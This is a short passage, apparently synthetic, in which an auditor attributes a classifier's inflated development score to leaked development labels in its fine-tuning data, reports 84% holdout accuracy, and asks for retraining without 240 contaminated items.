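The auditor concludes that the suspect classifier probably learned the labels of development items from its fine-tuning data, and that this raised its development score by about 3 points (plausibly 2 to 5). The holdout is harder, which accounts for about another 3 points of the gap. The remaining 2.6 points could be chance or selection optimism. The auditor reports 84% as the classifier's accuracy on the holdout, rejects the 93% figure, and asks the builders to retrain without the 240 items.
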